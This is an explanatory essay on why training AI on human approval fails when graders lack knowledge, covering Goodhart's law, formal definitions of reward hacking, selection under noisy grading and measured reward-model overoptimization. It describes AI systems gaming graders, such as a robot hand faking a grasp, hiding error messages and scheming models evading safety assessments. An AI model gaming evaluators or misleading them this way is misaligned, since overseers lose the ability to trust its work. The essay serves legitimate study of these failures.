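# When humans cannot judge an AI's work: proxy gaming or missing knowledge

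## Training on human approval and the tasks graders cannot judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their work. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Most people would struggle to define a good summary, for example, but they can read two summaries and say which they prefer. RLHF turns many such preferences into a training signal. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called RLHF the central method for finetuning the best language models of the day.

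Developers have since added other sources of reward. In much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, so nobody needs to read each response. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of training with large gains in reasoning. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with many steps often can't be checked thisway, so developers use models that have learned from human judgments, or language models acting as judges. The paper says the resulting scores "remain proxies for the intended objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that training uses in place of what its designers want.

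RLHF depends on someone being able to tell good work from bad. When nobody can, training still produces a system whose work people approve of, but some of that work is wrong in ways they do not notice. Researchers explain this failure in two ways.

One explanation is that the system games an imperfect measure. Approval works well as a measure at first because it usually goes with quality. But training reinforces whatever raises approval, and eventually that includes outputs that raise approval without being better. Goodhart's law predicts this, since a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. Researchers use the term reward hacking for a high score on the proxy combined with poor performance on the true goal, though their formal definitions differ. If this explanation is complete, the remedy is a better measure.

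The other explanation is that the human judges lack knowledge that the system has, so even a perfect measure of their judgment would fail. Fixing this requires getting that knowledge to the judges, because measuring their judgment more exactly would not supply it.

### From verdicts to rewards

Call the person who judges the AI's output the grader, and the grader's verdict approval. An output can win approval without being correct.

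In the first of RLHF's three steps, the developer samples outputs from a model that can already produce text and asks graders to judge them, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. Casper and colleagues write the grader's verdict as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the example and ε is random noise. The correct answer is not in the formula, so it can affect the verdict only through what the human knows or notices.

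In the second step, the developer fits a reward model to predict graders' judgments, because training the main model takes far more judgments than people can give. The reward model takes an output and returns a score. For pairwise comparisons, a common method subtracts the second output's score from the first's and converts the difference, d, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), that a grader would prefer the first. A difference of 2 gives a probability of about 88%. The developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the graders' choices. If graders split evenly between two answers, the best fit is a difference of zero, so both answers earn the same reward.

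In the third step, the AI produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the AI to raise its average score. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and they may repeat the cycle several times with new verdicts. Some developers use another AI to supply some or all of the verdicts instead of humans. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), current pipelines often use either human or machine labels, and both can be unstable because human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle.

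Casper and colleagues treat mistakes in graders' verdicts and mistakes in the reward model as separate problems. A reward model can misjudge outputs even if every verdict it learned from was correct, because it has to extrapolate from a finite sample. The AI may then find outputs that the reward model overrates but a grader would immediately reject. Collecting new verdicts on those outputs helps, at least for a while, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the verdicts themselves. If a grader always makes the same mistake, more verdicts from that grader will only train the reward model to repeat it more reliably.

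### Hard to do and hard to check

A very difficult task can still be gradable. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread, went unproved for more than a century and a half. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. People can barely read it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the corresponding paper as 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge suspects are unnecessary.

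One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had vetted. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Nobody had to follow Alpöge's argument. An AI trained against checks like these earns reward for valid proofs, whether or not the people running the training know any number theory.

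Even when work is easy to check, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of Lean seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. An expert would spot this at a glance, but other statements are much longer. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, some of which, as far as Buzzard knew in mid-November, no human had carefully checked. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in October 2026, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's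 main theorem. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, at least, was short, and experts had already looked it over.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which present AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. The research ends in a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers cannot measure this directly, because they would have to put the system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They instead measure things such as performance on honesty tests or signals inside the network, and then judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine the results. Ten reassuring papers that all rest on the same unproved assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent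 ones. A reviewer could find no mistake in any of the ten and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they easily recognize buses in pictures, though hardly any of them could specify what makes a picture contain one. But on fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, Bowkis and colleagues write, "human approval does not indicate correctness". In most of science, bad judgments are eventually discovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, until experiment and a better theory corrected them. An error in a safety assessment, however, could be discovered only when a dangerous system is deployed.

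An earlier and more hopeful view comes from Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time leading alignment research at OpenAI. He argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who won a chess game without being able to play like the winner. He expected this to be true of AI safety research too. His view conflicts with the later paper less than it seems to, because a safety assessment may be easier to judge than to write and still be too hard for the available reviewers to judge well. Leike also drew a graph on which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises with progress, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected RLHF to start failing where the lines cross. His example was an AI that writes an entire codebase, where a person would miss many of the subtle bugs.

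### Three ways for a verdict to go wrong

Casper and colleagues list three separate reasons why graders fail on such work, and add a fourth, carelessness, which better working conditions and quality control can reduce. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

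Partial observability is one of the tractable problems. The grader sees a rendering of what the AI did, which can leave out what matters. In one case that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on the screen as reaching for it. AI judges have this problem too. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an AI judge scored video clips whose camera angle hid the outcome of the task, until people inspected the clips and the researchers rendered them again. Casper and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to show the grader everything the AI could observe.

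They call it a fundamental problem that some tasks are too hard to judge even when the grader has full information and plenty of time. Human intelligence has limits, they argue, so nobody should expect people to evaluate superhuman work on complex tasks properly. Their evidence includes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Assessing the safety of an AI system is much harder than summarizing a passage.

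The third problem, which the paper also calls fundamental, is that graders can be misled. Training rewards whatever wins approval, including a confident tone in a wrong answer. Better graders would be harder to fool, but they would still make mistakes, and training would keep rewarding answers that exploit those mistakes.

Calling partial observability tractable requires a qualification, because giving a grader all of the AI's observations does not give the grader the AI's conclusions. A radiologist and a patient's brother can look at the same scan, but the brother will not know what it means. Likewise, an AI may infer a latent fact, one that the grader cannot observe directly, from data that both of them have. Moving the camera helps when the grader has a bad view, but it does not supply a missing inference, so that case belongs with the tasks that are too hard.

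The robotic hand involved both missing knowledge and gaming, so the first two problems cannot be assigned solely to missing knowledge and the third solely to gaming. The graders lacked a fact about depth, and training produced the one movement that exploited this. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same combination in AI-written research, where training for approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A grader's ignorance allows an error to be rewarded, and optimization then makes that error more likely. Isolating the effect of ignorance requires removing the reward model's faults and any ability the AI has to change the grader's mind.

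### A hundred questions

Suppose an AI must answer 100 yes/no questions. The grader judges 70 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly, with full confidence each time. The AI knows 95 of the answers and gets the other 5 wrong, all of them among the 30 that the grader misjudges. Suppose also that the reward model correctly predicts the grader's verdict on every answer.

Each approved answer earns one point. To earn all 100 points, the AI must always give the answer the grader believes, which is right on only 70 questions. If it reports its own beliefs instead, it is right on 95 questions but earns 75 points: 70 where both are right, and 5 where both are wrong in the same way. It loses the other 25 points on the questions where it is right and the grader is wrong. Training that raises the reward from 75 to 100 therefore lowers the number of right answers from 95 to 70.

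The failure in this story comes entirely from confident error, in which the grader is wrong and rewards the wrong answer. There is no gap between the reward model and the grader to exploit, and no one has persuaded the grader of anything.

In a variant called acknowledged ignorance, the only change is that the grader admits to not knowing the answers to the 30 questions and gives half a point for either answer, despite still leaning the wrong way. The honest AI earns 70 points on the questions the grader can judge and 15 on the rest, for a total of 85. An AI that imitates the grader's guesses also earns 85.

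| What the AI does | Right answers | Reward under confident error | Reward under acknowledged ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what it believes | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| Gives the grader's belief or best guess | 70 | 100 | 85 |

When graders admit they cannot judge an answer, they stop penalizing honesty but do not start rewarding it. Any set of answers to the 30 questions earns the same 15 points, even if every answer is wrong. The AI's behavior on those questions depends on the habits it brought to training and on how it generalizes from the other 70, neither of which the reward on those 30 can determine.

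The tie also breaks in favor of imitation if the grader is confidently wrong on even one question the AI can answer. If the grader is confidently wrong on 10 of the 30 questions and admits ignorance on the other 20, and the AI's 5 gaps fall among the 20, honest answers earn 80 points and imitation earns 90. Real grading probably contains many confident errors, because a grader who overlooks a critical error in a summary will usually think the summary is good and see no reason to abstain.

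### What counts as an ideal proxy

The flawless reward model in the example measured human judgment perfectly in one sense, but it still led to 30 wrong answers. Whether that decides between the two explanations depends on what a perfect measure is supposed to capture. "Human judgment" could reasonably refer to any of several quantities that lie between the number that training maximizes and the truth.

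The table below applies them to the same 100 questions, with a confident grader. The last column shows how many questions have a correct highest-scoring answer. The figures 70, 95 and 100 follow from the example, and the other three are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | What it adds to the row above | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's score (imperfect, as in practice) | | 60 |
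| The grader's actual verdict | Corrects the reward model's mispredictions | 70 |
| The grader's verdict after unlimited time | Corrects haste, fatigue and inattention | 78 |
| The grader's verdict with AI help | Corrects errors a person can confirm but would not find | 88 |
| The verdict of someone who knows all the AI knows | Adds whatever the AI knew and the help left out | 95 |
| The truth | Adds what the AI does not know either | 100 |

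The rows may come in a different order in practice, and the position of the AI help row is the least certain. In Leike's codebase example, a person who would never have found a bug can check it once a second model points to the line and the input that triggers it. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also notes that AI critics sometimes invent problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such help on people checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own explanation, confidence and label. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The verdict with AI help therefore depends on how the assistant is designed, and a bad design could make it worse than the grader's own.

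The row for someone who knows everything the AI knows corresponds to what researchers call informed oversight. The Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also requires that the overseer always endorse outputs correctly. For feedback on a single output, the report describes an ideal in which the human understands all of the AI's reasons for producing it and has unlimited ability to reflect. This ideal combines the benefits of several rows.

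An "ideal proxy of human judgment" can mean any of the four quantities between the reward model's score and the truth. An engineer who wants a reward model without errors means the grader's actual verdict. In that sense the second explanation is clearly right, since a perfect proxy yields 70 right answers from an AI that knows 95. Giving the grader unlimited time or AI help reduces the shortfall but, on these figures, does not remove it. If the ideal is the verdict of a fully informed person, a perfect proxy yields 95, and the 5 remaining errors are gaps in the AI's own knowledge that no grader who knows only what the AI knows could correct. Someone who favors the first explanation can then attribute every failure higher up the table to a proxy falling short of the ideal. Two people could therefore agree about each of the 100 questions and still disagree about whether a perfect proxy would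 fail, because they define the ideal differently.

The difference in remedies matters more than the choice of words. More verdicts bring the reward model closer to the grader. Developers can pay graders to spend more time, and engineers can build better assistants and test them on questions with known answers. Getting from an assisted verdict to a fully informed one is harder, because the grader cannot easily tell whether the verdict is fully informed. Leike pointed out in 2023 that an assistant that helps with work people cannot evaluate is itself doing work they cannot evaluate, so it is hard to know when to trust it. A grader who does not know what is missing cannot distinguish an assistant that has passed on everything relevant from one that has left something out.

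## What Goodhart's law says about approval as a measure

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. Neither version specifies how a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure, or how bad the result is. When an AI is trained on a grader's approval, the grader's mistakes may only waste some of the training effort, or they may leave the AI worse than it was before training, depending on how the mistakes relate to the quality of the work.

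### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who wants a high value of some goal but does not know enough to select for it directly, so selects for a metric instead. For an AI developer, the goal is good work and the metric is the grader's approval. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

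In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise. Suppose graders score thousands of summaries, and each score depends partly on how tired the grader was. The summary with the top score is probably good, but it probably also had a generous grader, so its score is higher than it deserves. Every inexact measure has this problem. Averaging several graders' scores reduces the noise, as long as the graders do not all make the same mistake.

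Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Similarly, a code reviewer's approval might track quality closely for programs of fifty lines but hardly at all for programs of fifty thousand. Reward models can also fail this way, by learning too simple a rule. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers were better. It may keep scoring longer answers higher, so the AI's answers grow past the length at which the rule was true.

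Causal Goodhart comes from acting on a correlation without understanding its cause. Suppose graders tend to approve of answers with many citations, because people who know a subject write better answers and also cite more. A developer who notices this might tell the AI to cite more. Approval may go up, but the AI won't know any more about the subject. In the crudest version, someone changes the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

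Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. In one story, possibly a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. Training on approval also ties an incentive to a metric. An AI that writes software might earn more approval by hiding error messages from the grader, an example of what researchers call deceptive inflation. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they warned that their results might not carry over to models that are.

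Missing knowledge can contribute to all four kinds of failure. Compared with a layperson, an expert gives less noisy scores, stays reliable on longer programs, is less impressed by citations, and is more likely to notice a missing error message. A failure's category therefore does not show whether a better-informed grader would have prevented it.

### Skalse's definition: approval up, quality down

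Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing what to do. Write A(π) for the average approval that policy π earns and Q(π) for the average quality of its work. Approval and quality form a hackable pair if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

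A(π) < A(π′) and Q(π) > Q(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would raise approval and lower quality. If no switch between two policies would do this, approval and quality are an unhackable pair.

Their simplest example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, its reward and the owner's goal form an unhackable pair, because no plan can score higher than another while cleaning fewer rooms. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer the second plan, so this pair is hackable.

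Skalse and colleagues prove that, when an AI can vary its behavior continuously, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The argument is easiest to follow when the AI can pick a policy at random and stick with it. Suppose approval and quality are an unhackable pair and neither is constant. Then some policy is best by both measures, and some policy is worst by both. The AI can mix the two, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same approval as one of these mixtures and the same quality as one of them. If these are different mixtures, say λ = 0.6 for approval and λ = 0.4 for quality, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 has lower approval than the policy but higher quality, which makes the pair hackable. So the two mixtures must be the same for every policy, which means that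 approval and quality rank all policies in the same order.

The situation is better when the AI can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem with the correction that it holds only if the policies differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each situation.

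If the grader is confidently wrong about 30 of the hundred questions from the previous section, approval and correctness are a hackable pair, because imitating the grader earns more points than answering honestly but gets fewer answers right. If the grader instead admits ignorance and gives half a point for any answer to those 30, approval on them is constant, which makes it unhackable but useless as a reward.

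Over all 100 questions, however, the pair is hackable even with an honest grader who admits ignorance. An AI that gets all 70 easy questions right and all 30 hard ones wrong earns 85 points. An AI that gets one easy question wrong but 25 of the hard ones right earns only 84 points, even though it has 94 right answers instead of 70. Nothing in training would push an AI from the second pattern to the first, because it could correct its one easy mistake and keep its 25 right answers to hard questions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend checking a trained policy separately before deploying it.

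### Laidlaw's definition: worse than the starting point

Almost every proxy is hackable by Skalse's standard, so the label barely separates good proxies from bad ones. People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary cases, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition on this. It defines ordinary cases by a base policy, such as typical human driving or the language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximizes it has lower true reward than the base policy.

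Their traffic simulation, in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, is a clear case. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But cars that maximize average speed learn to block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. The true reward, which is negative because it counts commuting time, fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

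If approval has no correlation with correctness, it is uninformative rather than hackable in this sense. A grader who flips a coin over each answer to a question in quantum chemistry, or gives every answer half a point, produces no measure of correctness that an AI could exploit. Training on such verdicts can still do damage by accident, but a developer who looked at the verdicts on ordinary answers would have found no reason to use them as a measure of correctness. Laidlaw and colleagues intend this result, pointing out that maximizing the exact negative of the true reward would also make things worse, and that nobody would call this hacking a proxy.

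Real graders are usually right about some questions and wrong about others, and then the classification depends on the base policy. The table applies Laidlaw's definition to the hundred questions, with a grader who is confidently wrong about 30. In every row, training for maximum approval ends with 70 right answers.

| Model before training | Right answers before training | Correlation between approval and correctness | Hackable proxy? |
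|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50 | 0.40 | No, training helps |
| Right on 80% of the questions the grader judges well and 80% of the rest | 80 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Reports its beliefs, 95 of them right | 95 | −0.13 | No, approval is not a proxy |

Training does the most damage in the last row, where it leads to 25 fewer right answers, but this is not reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition. The honest model is wrong only where the grader makes the same mistakes, so the grader approves all its wrong answers and rejects some of its right ones. The grader's knowledge is the same in all three rows.

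Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a remedy. They prove that the true reward improves by at least the gain in the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The penalty shrinks as r approaches 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the AI to perform well under the worst true reward that is consistent with a given r. Both methods are useful when somebody can estimate r. But nobody can calculate the correlation between approval and correctness on questions that no available grader can answer, and an estimate from easier questions may be much too high.

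### A broader definition

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) uses a much broader notion of reward hacking. It treats every evaluator as a lossy compression of the features that make an output good, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a simple score. Different outputs can therefore get the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator might give a valid proof and a fabricated one identical marks. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the AI toward outputs that score well while the true objective suffers.

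This broad definition of reward hacking covers human graders, AI judges and automatic checkers. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a math problem gives the same reward for a derivation and a lucky guess. The definition doesn't require a correlation or a base policy, so the fall from 95 right answers to 70 is reward hacking. A grader's ignorance is then another blind spot in the evaluator, which makes the missing-knowledge explanation a special case of proxy gaming.

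Compression is an odd word for a grader's ignorance, though. A reward model loses information when it reduces a grader's detailed opinion to one number. If the grader never knew whether the proof was valid, there was no such information to lose. The survey uses the same notation for both cases, but recording the grader's opinion in more detail would help only in the first.

An imperfect evaluator does not guarantee an eventual decline in quality, as a short calculation shows. Wang and colleagues also overstate what follows from their definition when they call this decline "a structural guarantee when optimizing compressed objectives".

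### Choosing the best-looking of 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and a developer keeps the one that the grader scores highest. The quality of each output, V, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader's score is V + X, where X is the grader's error. X is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and is independent of V, so the grader is no more likely to overrate bad work than good work.

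A perfect grader, with s = 0, would pick the best of the 1,000, which has an expected quality of about 3.24. With errors, the scores spread out more, and their standard deviation becomes √(1 + s²). The top score is therefore about 3.24 × √(1 + s²) on average. Only part of it is quality. For normal distributions, the expected quality of an output with score u is u/(1 + s²), a special case of a formula in Gao and colleagues, in which quality and error share the credit for a high score in proportion to their variances. Multiplying the top score by this fraction gives

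expected quality of the chosen output = 3.24/√(1 + s²).

If the grader's errors vary as much as quality does (s = 1), the chosen output has an expected quality of about 2.29, which is better than about 99% of outputs. If the errors vary three times as much as quality (s = 3), expected quality is about 1.02, which is better than about 85%. As s grows further, expected quality falls toward 0, the expected result of choosing at random, but never below it.

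Selecting harder does not hurt here either. With s = 3, increasing the number of outputs from 1,000 to a million raises expected quality, though only from about 1.0 to about 1.5. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses a similar model for human ratings of research plans written by an AI. It notes that if a rater's error is independent of a plan's quality, that alone ensures that selecting plans with high ratings is no worse, on average, than picking a plan at random.

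Even an extremely ignorant grader won't make the output worse than average if its mistakes are spread evenly over good and bad work and very large mistakes are extremely rare. In that case, the developer wastes effort on selection and gets a disappointing output.

### What it takes to do harm

With the other assumptions unchanged, the grader might instead score above-average outputs perfectly but make errors with a standard deviation of 3 on below-average ones. These errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so the grader is unbiased at every level of quality. The best of the good outputs scores about 3.2, but among the roughly 500 bad outputs, error raises the highest score to about 8.6. The top-scoring output is therefore almost always a bad one, and its expected quality is about −0.5, which is worse than the developer would get by picking at random.

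This grader makes fewer mistakes than the one in the s = 3 example, where every output was subject to errors of the same size and the expected quality was 1.02. The result depends on where the mistakes fall. An unbiased evaluator can still lead to a worse-than-random choice, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also notes, because selection favors the largest overestimates and the underestimates don't cancel them.

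Whether real graders are like this depends on the work. According to the post, ambitious plans are likely to vary more in quality and also be harder to evaluate, which would make quality and error dependent. The dependence can also be favorable, as when a good formal proof is easy to recognize because a computer can check it. But a fabricated argument may impress one reader and annoy another, and selecting for approval will favor the version that impresses.

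Confident error is a stark case of dependence because the largest overestimates go to the wrong answers. On the 30 questions that the grader gets wrong, it gives every wrong answer one point too many and every right answer one point too few.

Selecting on a score can raise quality even when the score's error depends on quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines a case in which quality and error follow a joint normal distribution and may be correlated. If the score and quality are positively correlated overall, expected quality rises without limit as selection on the score gets stricter. But the correlation between score and quality falls toward zero among the selected outputs. A developer who looked only at the top outputs might conclude that the score had become worthless, even though selecting on it had raised quality.

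The other cause of failure is heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Suppose a grader is perfect except that one output in 10,000 contains an accidental trigger and receives a bonus of 0 to 1,000 points, regardless of quality. With 100 outputs to choose from, a trigger is unlikely to appear, and the expected quality of the winner is about 2.5. With 100,000 outputs, about ten will contain triggers, and the winner will almost certainly be the one with the largest bonus. Its expected quality is close to 0, compared with 4.4 under a perfect grader.

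El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. When errors are heavy-tailed but independent of quality, more selection destroys the gains that less selection had achieved, and quality falls back to the average but not below it. Heavy tails combined with dependence can push quality below the average. In one example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the quality of the selected outputs falls toward zero, the lowest possible value in that model.

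Heavy tails would also defeat the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward has a heavy tail, an AI can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift. It can do this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. The average quality of its work may then be no better than before training.

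They then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They looked at the scores two open reward models gave to 30,000 random strings of text, and those one of the models gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one case was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03 and caused a large drift. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so it does not rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

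When graders are ignorant, dependence is probably the more important of the two. Human verdicts usually have an upper limit. If a grader can only approve or reject, the error on a single output is at most one point, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe. Extreme scores come mainly from reward models, whose scales have no upper limit. But a grader with a bounded scale can still approve of bad work more often than good work.

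### Measuring the decline

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can optimize a language model against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human verdicts were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human grader with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It produced 100,000 verdicts on pairs of answers, and they held back 10% of these for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, and then optimized a language model's answers against each of them.

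They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. In both cases the gold model's score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score generally kept rising.

Simple formulas fit the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score was close to d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, d(α − β log d).

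Larger reward models and more verdicts both delayed the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 verdicts did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. In the main comparison, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early.

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain these curves by itself, because normally distributed, independent noise only slows improvement, as in the selection example. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the AI moves toward answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and they think the most likely cause is dependence between error and quality. The two explanations are compatible, since unfamiliar answers could be both worse and easier to overrate.

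The experiment treated the gold model's score as the truth, so it measured only the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. That is the lowest gap in the chain of proxies that runs from a reward model's score to the truth. If the gold model had given high scores to confident nonsense, an AI that produced confident nonsense would have counted as a success. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch between the judge's labels and what people want as a second source of overoptimization, which their setup does not capture. Their example is the same robotic hand that Casper and colleagues describe.

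Later experiments have extended the result without closing this gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same kind of curve appeared, and the formula for reinforcement learning fit it well. A language model that learns from a finite set of verdicts can also extrapolate badly from them, so the decline can occur without a separate reward model to exploit.

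Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much it helps to collect more comparisons from a judge. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best answer from up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the highest score the judge gave before any decline. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that rule exactly, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain.

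Growth proportional to the number of comparisons, or to its square root, fit the data much worse. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the data were not enough to distinguish the two. Returns diminish very quickly under both. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve with noisy feedback, which is close to the selection example above.

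They also repeated the experiment with noisy verdicts, about a third of which differed from the judge's true preference. The pattern held, though the fit was slightly looser. This result is encouraging about careless graders, because random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but not about mistakes that graders share. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

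Repairing a flawed reward after an AI has optimized it has the same limit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that compares the AI's behavior with that of a safer reference policy and lowers the reward wherever the comparison shows it to be too high. In several simulated tasks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but a simulated judge made the comparisons. A human judge who preferred the exploit to the safer behavior would leave the error in place or make it worse.

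Laidlaw and colleagues ran a language-model experiment in which a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while adding their best penalty for drifting from the base policy raised it to 16.94. In most of their other environments, they also trained an AI directly on the true reward to see how well it could do. They didn't do this for the language model because they had found that, with enough optimization, an AI could hack the large reward model too.

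## Grading from partial information: a formal model

Gao and colleagues treated the judge's score as the truth and measured how far a reward model departed from it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how the judge's own score can differ from the truth. It assumes that the reward model copies the judge perfectly and that the judge reasons sensibly but sees only part of what the AI did, then works out what training would produce.

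The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object is an early case. The graders had the right goal, but they wrongly thought the robot had grasped the object, so they rewarded it. According to OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, the developers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### How good it is and how good it looks

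Lang and colleagues model each run of the AI as a sequence of states, s, which records everything relevant that happened. The run's true value, G(s), is the sum of the rewards for its states. The true quality of a policy π, J(π), is the average value of its runs.

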